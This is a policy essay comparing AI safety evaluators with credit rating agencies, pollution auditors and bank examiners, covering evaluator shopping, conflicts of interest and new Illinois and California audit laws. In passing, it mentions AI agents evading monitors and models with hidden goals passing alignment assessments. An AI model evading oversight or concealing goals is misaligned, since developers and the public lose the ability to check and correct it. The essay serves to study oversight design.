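The second agency makes the trusting investor slightly worse informed and the sophisticated investor much better informed. It does harm only if the issuer can choose between ratings after seeing them and the investor doesn't allow for that choice. If either condition isn't met, two agencies are clearly better than one.

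These conditions explain much of the difference between the two theories. Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose, and buyers assume the worst about a product without a certificate. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, the agencies make no such commitment, and some investors infer nothing from a missing rating. AI evaluators resemble Lizzeri's certifiers if their contracts settle what will be published before anyone knows the results, but they resemble the rating agencies if the developer decides afterwards.

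Two honest agencies are better for the market than one that inflates its ratings, so competition would help if it made agencies honest. Competition encourages honesty by lowering the fee an agency can get for a false good rating, but it also discourages honesty by leaving the agency with less future business to lose. When Bolton and colleagues extended their model to two periods, a single agency became dishonest under exactly the same condition as two competing ones, so the single agency was always better for the market.

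They also examined remedies. If issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, each agency would be paid regardless of what it found and would have no reason to lie, and issuers could not choose between them. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed on a weaker remedy with the three largest agencies in 2008, under which issuers would pay them up front. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still arrange for an agency not to publish a bad one. OpenAI's assurance that it never makes payment depend on results has the same limitation. It addresses the worry that an assessor might sell a good result, but OpenAI could still choose between honest results. Up-front payment also gives an agency less reason to do careful work.

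A developer gains more from shopping among evaluators when the thing being judged is complicated. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) summarises a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) in which more complex assets lead to more shopping and to a systematic bias in the ratings that issuers disclose, even though the agencies are honest. In the example of the four evaluators, doubling the standard deviation from 10 points to 20 would double the overstatement in the best report, to about 21 points. AI evaluation is complicated enough for this to matter, as METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed. A developer that wanted a low estimate would only need to find an evaluator that sincerely preferred the convenient rule for scoring cheating.

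### Do issuers shop for credit ratings?

Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that people in the market don't know which agencies saw a deal but weren't hired to rate it.

An issuer's opportunity to shop for ratings depends on what is being rated. The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn cite several studies that found no evidence of ratings shopping for corporate bonds. But agencies can't rate structured products, such as bundles of mortgages, from public accounts, so an issuer can avoid a rating by refusing to hand over information.

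Even for structured products, the evidence is mixed. If issuers hide bad ratings, products with a single published rating should do worse later. Two of the studies that Bolton and colleagues review found that later downgrades were larger and more likely for these products, although in one study only 1% of the deals had a single rating. A third study found no evidence that collateralised debt obligations, a particularly complex kind of structured product, defaulted less often when they had several ratings.

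### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened to corporate bond ratings when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much more in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore test whether S&P's and Moody's ratings got worse where Fitch grew most, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

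They found that the ratings did get worse. S&P's and Moody's ratings rose towards the top of the scale and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment-grade") ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

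Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. They found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew than in others. They also repeated the analysis with a forecast of Fitch's growth based only on its 1995 market share, which later events could not have influenced.

Shopping can't explain the result, because S&P and Moody's published their ratings anyway. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency gives up fees it could earn by lowering its standards in order to protect its future business, and a new competitor weakens that incentive by taking some of the business away. An issuer can also refuse to pay an agency whose ratings it dislikes. The agency then loses its fee and its access to the company's private information, since agencies use such information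 only when the issuer pays. If this explanation is correct, a right to publish is not enough to protect an evaluator's standards, because a developer that can't suppress a report may still be able to penalize the evaluator by withholding fees and access.

Garages that test vehicle emissions could face a similar pressure. If only one garage does the tests, a driver whose car fails can't go elsewhere, so the garage risks little by being strict. If there are ten garages nearby, a strict one may lose the driver's next test and the repairs that go with it, even though it can't hide the result.

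Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged the finding about Fitch in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They used the same measure of competition but controlled for unobserved industry features that might affect both Fitch's share and the ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. This contradicts the earlier result on rating levels. It also weakens the result on default, because the same unobserved features could have made ratings less accurate.

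Results from other markets are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. In insurance, according to Becker and Milbourn, a 2008 study found that ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with the only established agency. They also cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors and whose forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a corporate bond's rating may take ten or twenty years to be tested. So the Fitch study is a reason to worry about adding evaluators that the developer pays or admits, but it doesn't show that competition among them usually lowers standards.

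Fitch's growth also changed how investors combined ratings. Until July 2005, an important Lehman Brothers bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three. The middle of three ratings is never below the lower of two of them, so the change could move a bond up but never down. Similarly, if a regulator that had required two evaluators to both clear a model added a third and required only two of the three to clear it, release would become easier even if the third was as strict as the others.

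### An agency that the issuer could not drop

Egan-Jones Ratings sells its ratings to investors, so a company can't choose whether Egan-Jones rates it, and can't punish the agency by taking its fees elsewhere. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings improved significantly. They responded more to changes in a company's credit risk, and the market reacted more when S&P changed them, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014).

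Egan-Jones decided when to start covering each company, which makes it harder to tell whether its coverage influenced S&P. If it began when investors were already becoming curious about a company, S&P might have paid closer attention anyway. But a similar change occurred in China, where the established issuer-paid agencies inflated their ratings less after China Bond Rating, which does not rely on fees from issuers, entered the market.

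Egan-Jones doesn't have to be better than S&P to have this effect, and it probably isn't. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. An outside evaluator with less skill and access than the dedicated one might therefore still be worth having, because the dedicated evaluator knows that someone may contradict it in public.

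The companies seem to have become more candid too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company. The effect was stronger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings and where managers had more reason to hide bad news. Companies also reversed accounting choices that had made their profits look better. Coverage by S&P had no such effect. Managers presumably saw less point in hiding problems that investors were likely to hear about anyway.

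The contrast with Fitch suggests that the number of evaluators matters less than whether the developer can drop the additional one. Both agencies added to the competition S&P faced. But an issuer unhappy with S&P could give more of its business to Fitch, and it had no way to drop Egan-Jones. The contrast is only suggestive, because the evidence that Fitch did harm is disputed and the evidence that Egan-Jones helped comes from one small agency. It does agree with the theory, since a developer can't shop around among evaluators it can't drop.

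Investor-paid rating agencies are rare because they are hard to fund. Rating agencies used to charge their readers, and Becker and Milbourn repeat an observation that the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, finds in a model that investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but don't take over the market, partly because some investors free-ride on those who pay. He also concludes that such ratings reduce welfare overall because they duplicate existing work. That objection is weaker for AI, where missing a serious hazard could be far worse than repeating an evaluation.

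### What carries over to AI

Outsiders can test publicly sold AI models without the developer's permission, much as they can rate corporate bonds without the issuer's help. Testing a model that only the developer uses requires the developer's cooperation, as rating a structured product requires the issuer's. Shopping for a favorable evaluator is therefore easiest with these internal models, which Apollo Research and METR worry about most. An AI evaluator modeled on Egan-Jones would also be least able to prevent it there.

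Several evaluators refuse payment, but they can still lose their access. That loss would hurt a nonprofit that exists to examine AI systems, even if its income didn't change. The nonprofit would also lose influence, and might become less attractive to donors and to researchers looking for a job. But people who founded an organisation to prevent catastrophes may care more about accuracy than about being invited back. None of the studies of rating agencies show how such people behave, because those agencies were selling a product.

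An evaluator that depends on a few large customers can also become wary of offending them. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of subprime mortgage deals in which twelve firms arranged 80% of the business. Their model predicts that rating agencies will be more lenient towards issuers that bring them more work, and they cite evidence from 2004 to 2006 that larger issuers' mortgage securities lost more of their value than smaller issuers' did. AI evaluators depend on even fewer companies. METR's spring report covered four developers, and an evaluator that works with only one would have more to lose by offending it.

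For now, the small number of evaluators limits how much a developer can shop around. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different subject, so it can't choose the most favourable of four reports on the same claim. It could still choose which claims to have assessed, or decline to renew an agreement. Dropping METR would be conspicuous, because few organisations could replace it and both OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that they work with it. Training more evaluators would help readers in other ways, but if twenty organisations could do the same work, a developer could replace one without attracting much attention.

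Anthropic's tiers differ in how far they allow shopping. If Anthropic put four evaluators on the lowest tier to work on one claim, it could approve only the most favourable report, as in the first example, so each added evaluator would give it more choice. Anthropic has no veto on the top tier, so each evaluator added there would give readers another report, whatever the evaluator found. On either tier, Anthropic could still decide whom to invite the following year.

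Reputation is a weaker safeguard for AI evaluators than for rating agencies. Agencies rate thousands of bonds, and some default, so investors can eventually tell which agency was right. An evaluator that calls the risk of catastrophe very low will probably appear correct for years, whether or not it was careful. Some narrower claims can be tested sooner. If an evaluator concludes that a developer's monitors catch nearly all misbehaviour and agents then evade them for weeks, readers will know that its work was flawed.

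Readers would also learn more from a change of evaluator if they knew the reason for it. Suppose Transluce finishes its six weeks at OpenAI, publishes a critical report and doesn't return for the fuller assessment planned for 2027. OpenAI might have dropped it because of the criticism, or Transluce might have found the access too poor to be worth its time. Readers would learn something different about OpenAI in each case, but they could find out which had happened only if Transluce were free to say.

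## What keeps an evaluator independent of the developer?

An evaluator may become lenient just from working with a developer for years, even if the developer never threatens to drop it. Over those years the evaluator also learns where to look for problems, so a dedicated evaluator is better than a series of newcomers only if its experience outweighs its leniency.

### How familiarity changes an evaluator

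Some of the leniency comes from dependence. An organisation that has built its staff and methods around one developer has more to lose each year if that developer turns it away. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may also come to trust them, and find it awkward to write that a friend did careless work. Some may hope the developer will hire them, though this could make them more rigorous if the developer likes to hire people who find serious flaws.

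An evaluator may also be reluctant to contradict itself. Suppose it approves a developer's monitoring in spring and discovers in autumn that the monitoring never covered some of the agents. To report the fault, it has to admit that it missed the same fault six months earlier.

The table uses invented figures to show how experience and leniency might combine.

| Year with the developer | Evaluator finds a given fault | Evaluator reports it, if found | Reader hears of the fault |
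|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| 2 | 65% | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 5 | 82% | 60% | 49% |

The reader learns the most in the third year. By the fifth, the evaluator is more skilled than ever, but the reader learns little more than in the first year. Outsiders would find this decline hard to notice because the evaluator would have real expertise.

Factory inspections show both effects. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which private auditors checked whether suppliers were following a code of conduct. The audits covered nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when their team had less experience or training, but also when the team had visited that supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer,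 and when everyone on the team was a man.

So auditors with more auditing experience reported more violations, while those who had audited the particular supplier before reported fewer. Suppliers may have fixed their problems after the first visit, but that would not explain a difference between returning and new auditors at suppliers with equally long audit histories. According to the paper's abstract, the relevant factor was whether the individual auditors had been there before.

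Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews studies of financial auditors and of those who monitor government programmes and supply chains. It similarly concludes that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a longstanding relationship with the firm or a chance to sell it other services.

One remedy is to make companies change auditors every few years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended this for financial auditors at the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). In AI, changing the whole organisation would take a lot of work, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. If familiarity with the developer mainly weakens the independence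 of individual staff, an evaluator could rotate its people instead. If METR replaced the two longest-serving of its six staff at Anthropic each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and the newcomers could learn from the four who remained.

But rotation doesn't change who chooses the next auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same industrial plant, and the audits were still largely worthless.

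### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any auditor who filed a false report.

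Plants, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system:

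1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
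4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks". The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced back-checks at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

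The auditors that plants hired themselves reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

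The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, while the back-checks found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was more likely to report a violation at a plant it had been assigned to than at one that had hired it. The firms' honesty therefore depended on the arrangement they worked under, and better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

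Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The difference was also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

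The regulator's penalties help to explain which plants reduced their pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that had serious penalties to fear, which suggests that better evaluation of AI would do less for safety if nobody acted on bad findings.

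#### Why the parts are hard to separate

Each plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much any one part contributed. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors had been paid more without back-checks, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings, or passed some of it back to the plant. If back-checks had come without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. A randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

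There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the reward for accuracy and the back-checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the reward began. This timing suggests that the reward had an effect, though something else could have changed at that moment. Back-checks also seem to have had a separate effect. Audit firms that had recently had one reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too.

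The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking over a longer period.

#### Which parts would work for AI?

Paying auditors in Gujarat from a central pool meant that their income no longer depended on the plants they audited. A similar pool would do little to make METR more independent, because METR already refuses payment. METR does need access from developers, so the equivalent reform would guarantee its access next year regardless of what it wrote this year.

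Random assignment would be harder with AI evaluators. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and they all measured the same pollutants by standard methods. AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Few of them could replace Apollo in a study of subversion. But somebody other than the developer could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may be better where an auditor has to spend a lot of time learning a client's books. Evaluators also have to spend a lot of time learning a developer's internal systems.

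Back-checks might work better for AI than for pollution, because a developer can save a checkpoint and its transcripts so that a second evaluator can examine exactly what the first one saw, whereas a plant's emissions change between readings. If someone picked one claim in five for a second examination only after the first evaluator had filed its report, that evaluator would have to treat every claim as one that might be checked. This would cost far less than having two evaluators examine everything.

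Such checks, and any pay tied to them, work best for measurable claims, such as how often a monitor catches misbehaviour planted to test it. They would be of little use for a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "very low".

### Are bank examiners a good model?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work for a public authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but it has some choice of supervisor. An American bank can take its charter from the federal government or from a state, and that choice affects which agencies supervise it. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a federal charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

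Public examiners can also be lenient, as bank supervision in the United States has shown. After a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors began to alternate in examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ended in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Both supervisors followed the same rules, and the schedule did not depend on how the bank was doing, so any persistent difference in ratings had to come from the supervisors.

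*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors upgraded them more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for the quality of a bank's management, which probably left the most to the examiner's judgment.

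The leniency seems to have done harm. States where the gap was wider had more bank failures, and individual banks with a wide gap were more likely to fail later. This fits the explanation that state supervisors put off corrective action, but it doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that state supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was doing badly. Local unemployment explained more of the difference than anything else they considered, though a lack of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for the suspicion that state examiners were corrupt or hoped for jobs in the banks they examined.

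Banning fees and job offers may not be enough to secure an evaluator's independence. The state supervisors apparently went easy on banks because they cared about the consequences of being strict. An AI evaluator could do the same if it believed that one developer was more careful than its rivals and that harsh criticism would help those rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research admitted to a related worry that their report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in.

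According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state regulators objected to some of the study's data and complained that two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System, one of the federal supervisors. That affiliation is a fair reason to check the analysis, but it doesn't explain why the recorded ratings differ. The 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says the inconsistency makes regulation less effective, while the abstract of a later version says only that it may.

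The study also provides little evidence about resident examiners, who spend years inside a large bank, as METR's staff might at Anthropic. Visiting teams examined the banks in the study, most of which were small. In 1996 the average bank in the rotation had assets of about $95 million to $160 million, depending on its type.

Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient when federal and state supervisors began alternating, instead of both supervising the banks they studied in every period. A developer that alternated yearly between a strict evaluator and a lenient one would save itself some trouble, but readers would get a strict examination only half the time, and the lenient evaluator might withdraw the strict one's criticisms. Readers would be better served if the strict evaluator took part every year.

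There was also some evidence that banks tidied up their accounts before federal examinations. A developer can prepare for a visiting evaluator in the same way, but it can't easily do so for one who is there every week. This is probably the best argument for resident examiners, despite the risk that they befriend the people they examine.

### Dividing what the evaluators know

Economists say that a firm has "captured" a regulator when the regulator serves the firm's interests instead of the public's. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting information among several regulators can make capture harder. A firm could offer money in return for silence, but an AI developer is more likely to offer continued access.

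Suppose a developer has two hidden hazards. If readers learn about one, the developer loses 8 because it has to delay a release. If they learn about both, it loses 12, because the second discovery adds less to the existing delay. An evaluator who knows about both hazards could ask for favours worth up to 12 in return for silence. A regulator that wants an honest report must therefore make honesty worth at least 12 to the evaluator.

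Now suppose two evaluators each know about one hazard, and neither knows whether the other hazard exists. An evaluator's silence saves the developer 8 if the other hazard doesn't exist, but only 4 if it does and the other evaluator reports it. An evaluator who wants to be certain the developer will agree can therefore ask for no more than 4 to stay silent. The regulator then only has to make honesty worth 4 to each evaluator, or 8 in total.

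So if one evaluator is honest, the developer would pay less for the other's silence. Laffont and Martimort's result applies when regulators ask only for what the firm would accept in every case. An evaluator willing to risk a refusal could ask for 8, and keeping both honest might then cost more than keeping one honest.

In *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont (2000) points out a bigger weakness: the argument assumes the regulators don't collude. If the two evaluators in the example shared their information, they could jointly ask for 12, and the regulator would be no better off than before. Laffont thinks this collusion is usually imperfect, particularly if the authority in charge controls who sees which information.

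OpenAI's autumn agreements divide information in roughly this way, though presumably for other reasons. To keep a serious problem quiet, OpenAI might have to persuade several organisations, each of which has seen different parts of its work, to stay silent. But evaluators who never share their findings will miss problems that show up only when those findings are combined. Evaluators could reduce this conflict too by filing sealed reports before they share anything.

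AI has no equivalent of the regulator in the example. Nobody currently makes honesty worth 4 or 12 to an evaluator, apart from the donors and colleagues who respect it for being frank. Dividing the information among evaluators makes it harder for the developer to keep them quiet, but it doesn't by itself give any of them a reason to speak.

Kofman and Lawarrée, in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, consider the case in which every available supervisor is willing to collude. The authority can send a second supervisor and set rewards so that each gains by exposing the other, even though both would be better off if both kept quiet. A second supervisor adds cost, but Gujarat's back-checks suggest a cheaper version, because the second checker looked at only a fifth of the readings.

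Laffont also warns against letting organisations supervise each other, since each can easily repay the other's leniency. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic gave two of OpenAI's a favourable verdict. A company that expected leniency in return might have published the same verdict. There is no evidence that the companies had such an understanding, and both published unflattering results. But readers would have more reason to worry about one if developers tested each other every year than after a single exchange.

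Laffont advises starting with a single regulator where skilled regulators are very scarce, and dividing the work once there are enough people to do it. He was writing about developing countries, but AI evaluation has a similar shortage.

### Commercial and personal ties

Accenture is a much larger business than any of the nonprofit evaluators, and Anthropic matters to it as a business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership that includes a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR describes its purpose as promoting Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly.

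Short and Toffel's review found that monitors were more lenient in this situation, though Accenture already has the other business and wouldn't need to win it. If Faculty reported that Anthropic's safeguards were poor, the report could make it harder to sell the products that Faculty's parent company helps to promote. Faculty's staff would see this problem even if nobody at Accenture gave them an order.

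When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which didn't mention it. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and that independence and transparency are therefore critical. He is right, but readers need to know what would protect Faculty if it criticised a partner of its parent company. A promise from Accenture that the joint business plays no part in decisions about Faculty's staff or budget would be a start, provided someone outside both companies could check it.

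In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that it calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, it also says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. The evaluators who wrote the letter may gain if it keeps out a large competitor, but the evidence on auditors who sell other services supports the condition on commercial business.

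METR meets the condition because it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It has other ties to them, which it has been unusually open about. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says its work with unreleased models and its subsidised use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some of the people who worked directly on the evaluation in question have close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

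A rule against all such ties would exclude most people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A narrower rule seems more practical. METR could keep anyone with a partner or close friend at Anthropic off the team that examines Anthropic but let them examine OpenAI. Disclosure also helps, though readers would still have to guess how much a shared office might affect a report.

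Refusing money doesn't give an evaluator much bargaining power either. SecureBio's agreement with OpenAI gave it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but it got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio went ahead with a narrower assessment and published these details. An evaluator that feels unable to refuse so little time is in a weak position to insist on other terms.

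### Working for one developer at a time

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another would have the company's employees watch the embedded teams work.

Banning an evaluator from working for other developers would protect secrets but make the evaluator more dependent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer will drop an evaluator over a critical report. An evaluator that divides its work equally among four developers risks losing a quarter of its work, for an expected loss of 5%. One that works for a single developer risks losing all of it, for an expected loss of 20%. The exclusive evaluator therefore has four times as much reason to soften its report, even though the developer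 is no more likely to drop it.

The ban's effect depends on whether it covers organisations or individuals. If it covered organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could repeat its study of four developers. Neither company seems to have insisted on a ban this broad, since OpenAI signed with METR in November, when METR already had a team inside Anthropic. If the ban covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each company, and losing one company would not leave METR without work.

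Even a ban that only stopped individuals from working at two companies would have drawbacks. Someone who has seen both companies' monitoring from the inside may notice that one lacks a check the other treats as standard. If the two teams also can't discuss what they have seen, METR would lose much of the benefit of working at both companies. It would also need twice as many qualified people, and the field has few.

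Having employees watch the evaluators avoids these problems but creates a worse one. An OpenAI researcher who saw three colleagues dismissed in October would probably say little to METR with a company representative in the room. Lending evaluators devices that stay on the premises, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot, limits what they can take away without limiting whom they can work for next. A waiting period could also help. If an individual evaluator had to wait six months before moving to a rival, many of the secrets would be out of date by then, and the evaluator's employer could keep working with both companies throughout.

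## Which appointment and reporting rules exist or are proposed for AI?

In 2026 most developers decided for themselves whether to admit an outside evaluator, and a contract set the terms. Governments are starting to take over some of these decisions. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, California has begun to regulate the auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will use outside evaluators.

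### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. California and New York also regulate such companies, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

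Each year the developer must hire "a third party" to audit its compliance with one section of the act, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the developer keeps its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the rules are good enough. Suppose a framework required an alignment assessment of every new model. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the developer had carried one out, but might not ask whether a model with hidden goals could have passed it, which was METR's doubt about Claude Opus 4.6.

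The audit could go further, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would have to judge whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its safety claims. An accounting firm and METR would probably examine those grounds in very different depth, and either could argue that it had done what the law requires.

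The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

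The 30-day deadline makes it hard for a developer to hide an audit it dislikes. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year without giving a reason. The audit rules also don't clearly stop it from paying several firms for informal trial reviews and then appointing the most lenient one for the official audit.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with AI development. For each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials will learn about models that outsiders can't test from these summaries, which they keep confidential, but they will have only the developer's account until the next audit.

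### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A developer might still want to, because if somebody sues over harm from its AI, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards. The audit doesn't settle the case, so the person suing could respond with their own expert.

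The second law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that companies use to comply with California's laws on AI. A registered auditor can't examine its own work or take on a client with which it has a financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. That wording is broader than Illinois's ban on financial interests. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might not count as a financial interest in Anthropic, but it is a business relationship.

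An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, they only have to wait until their part in the audit ends, so the hope of a job could still affect their work.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove it from the register. Under SB 813, the state will also develop procedures for withdrawing an organisation's designation, for instance after material misrepresentations in its audit reports. AI evaluation has lacked a public authority that can punish evaluators for dishonesty, and these penalties begin to supply one. But they will have little effect if nobody notices the dishonesty, and AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company without requiring anyone to publish it.

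An auditor whose work served both states could face conflicting rules. Illinois lets the developer forbid the auditor from copying or keeping materials, while California requires the auditor to keep the documentation needed to show the basis of its results for at least ten years. The California rule is better for checking the audit later, because it preserves evidence that a second evaluator would need to re-examine.

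### Voluntary commitments in the United States and Europe

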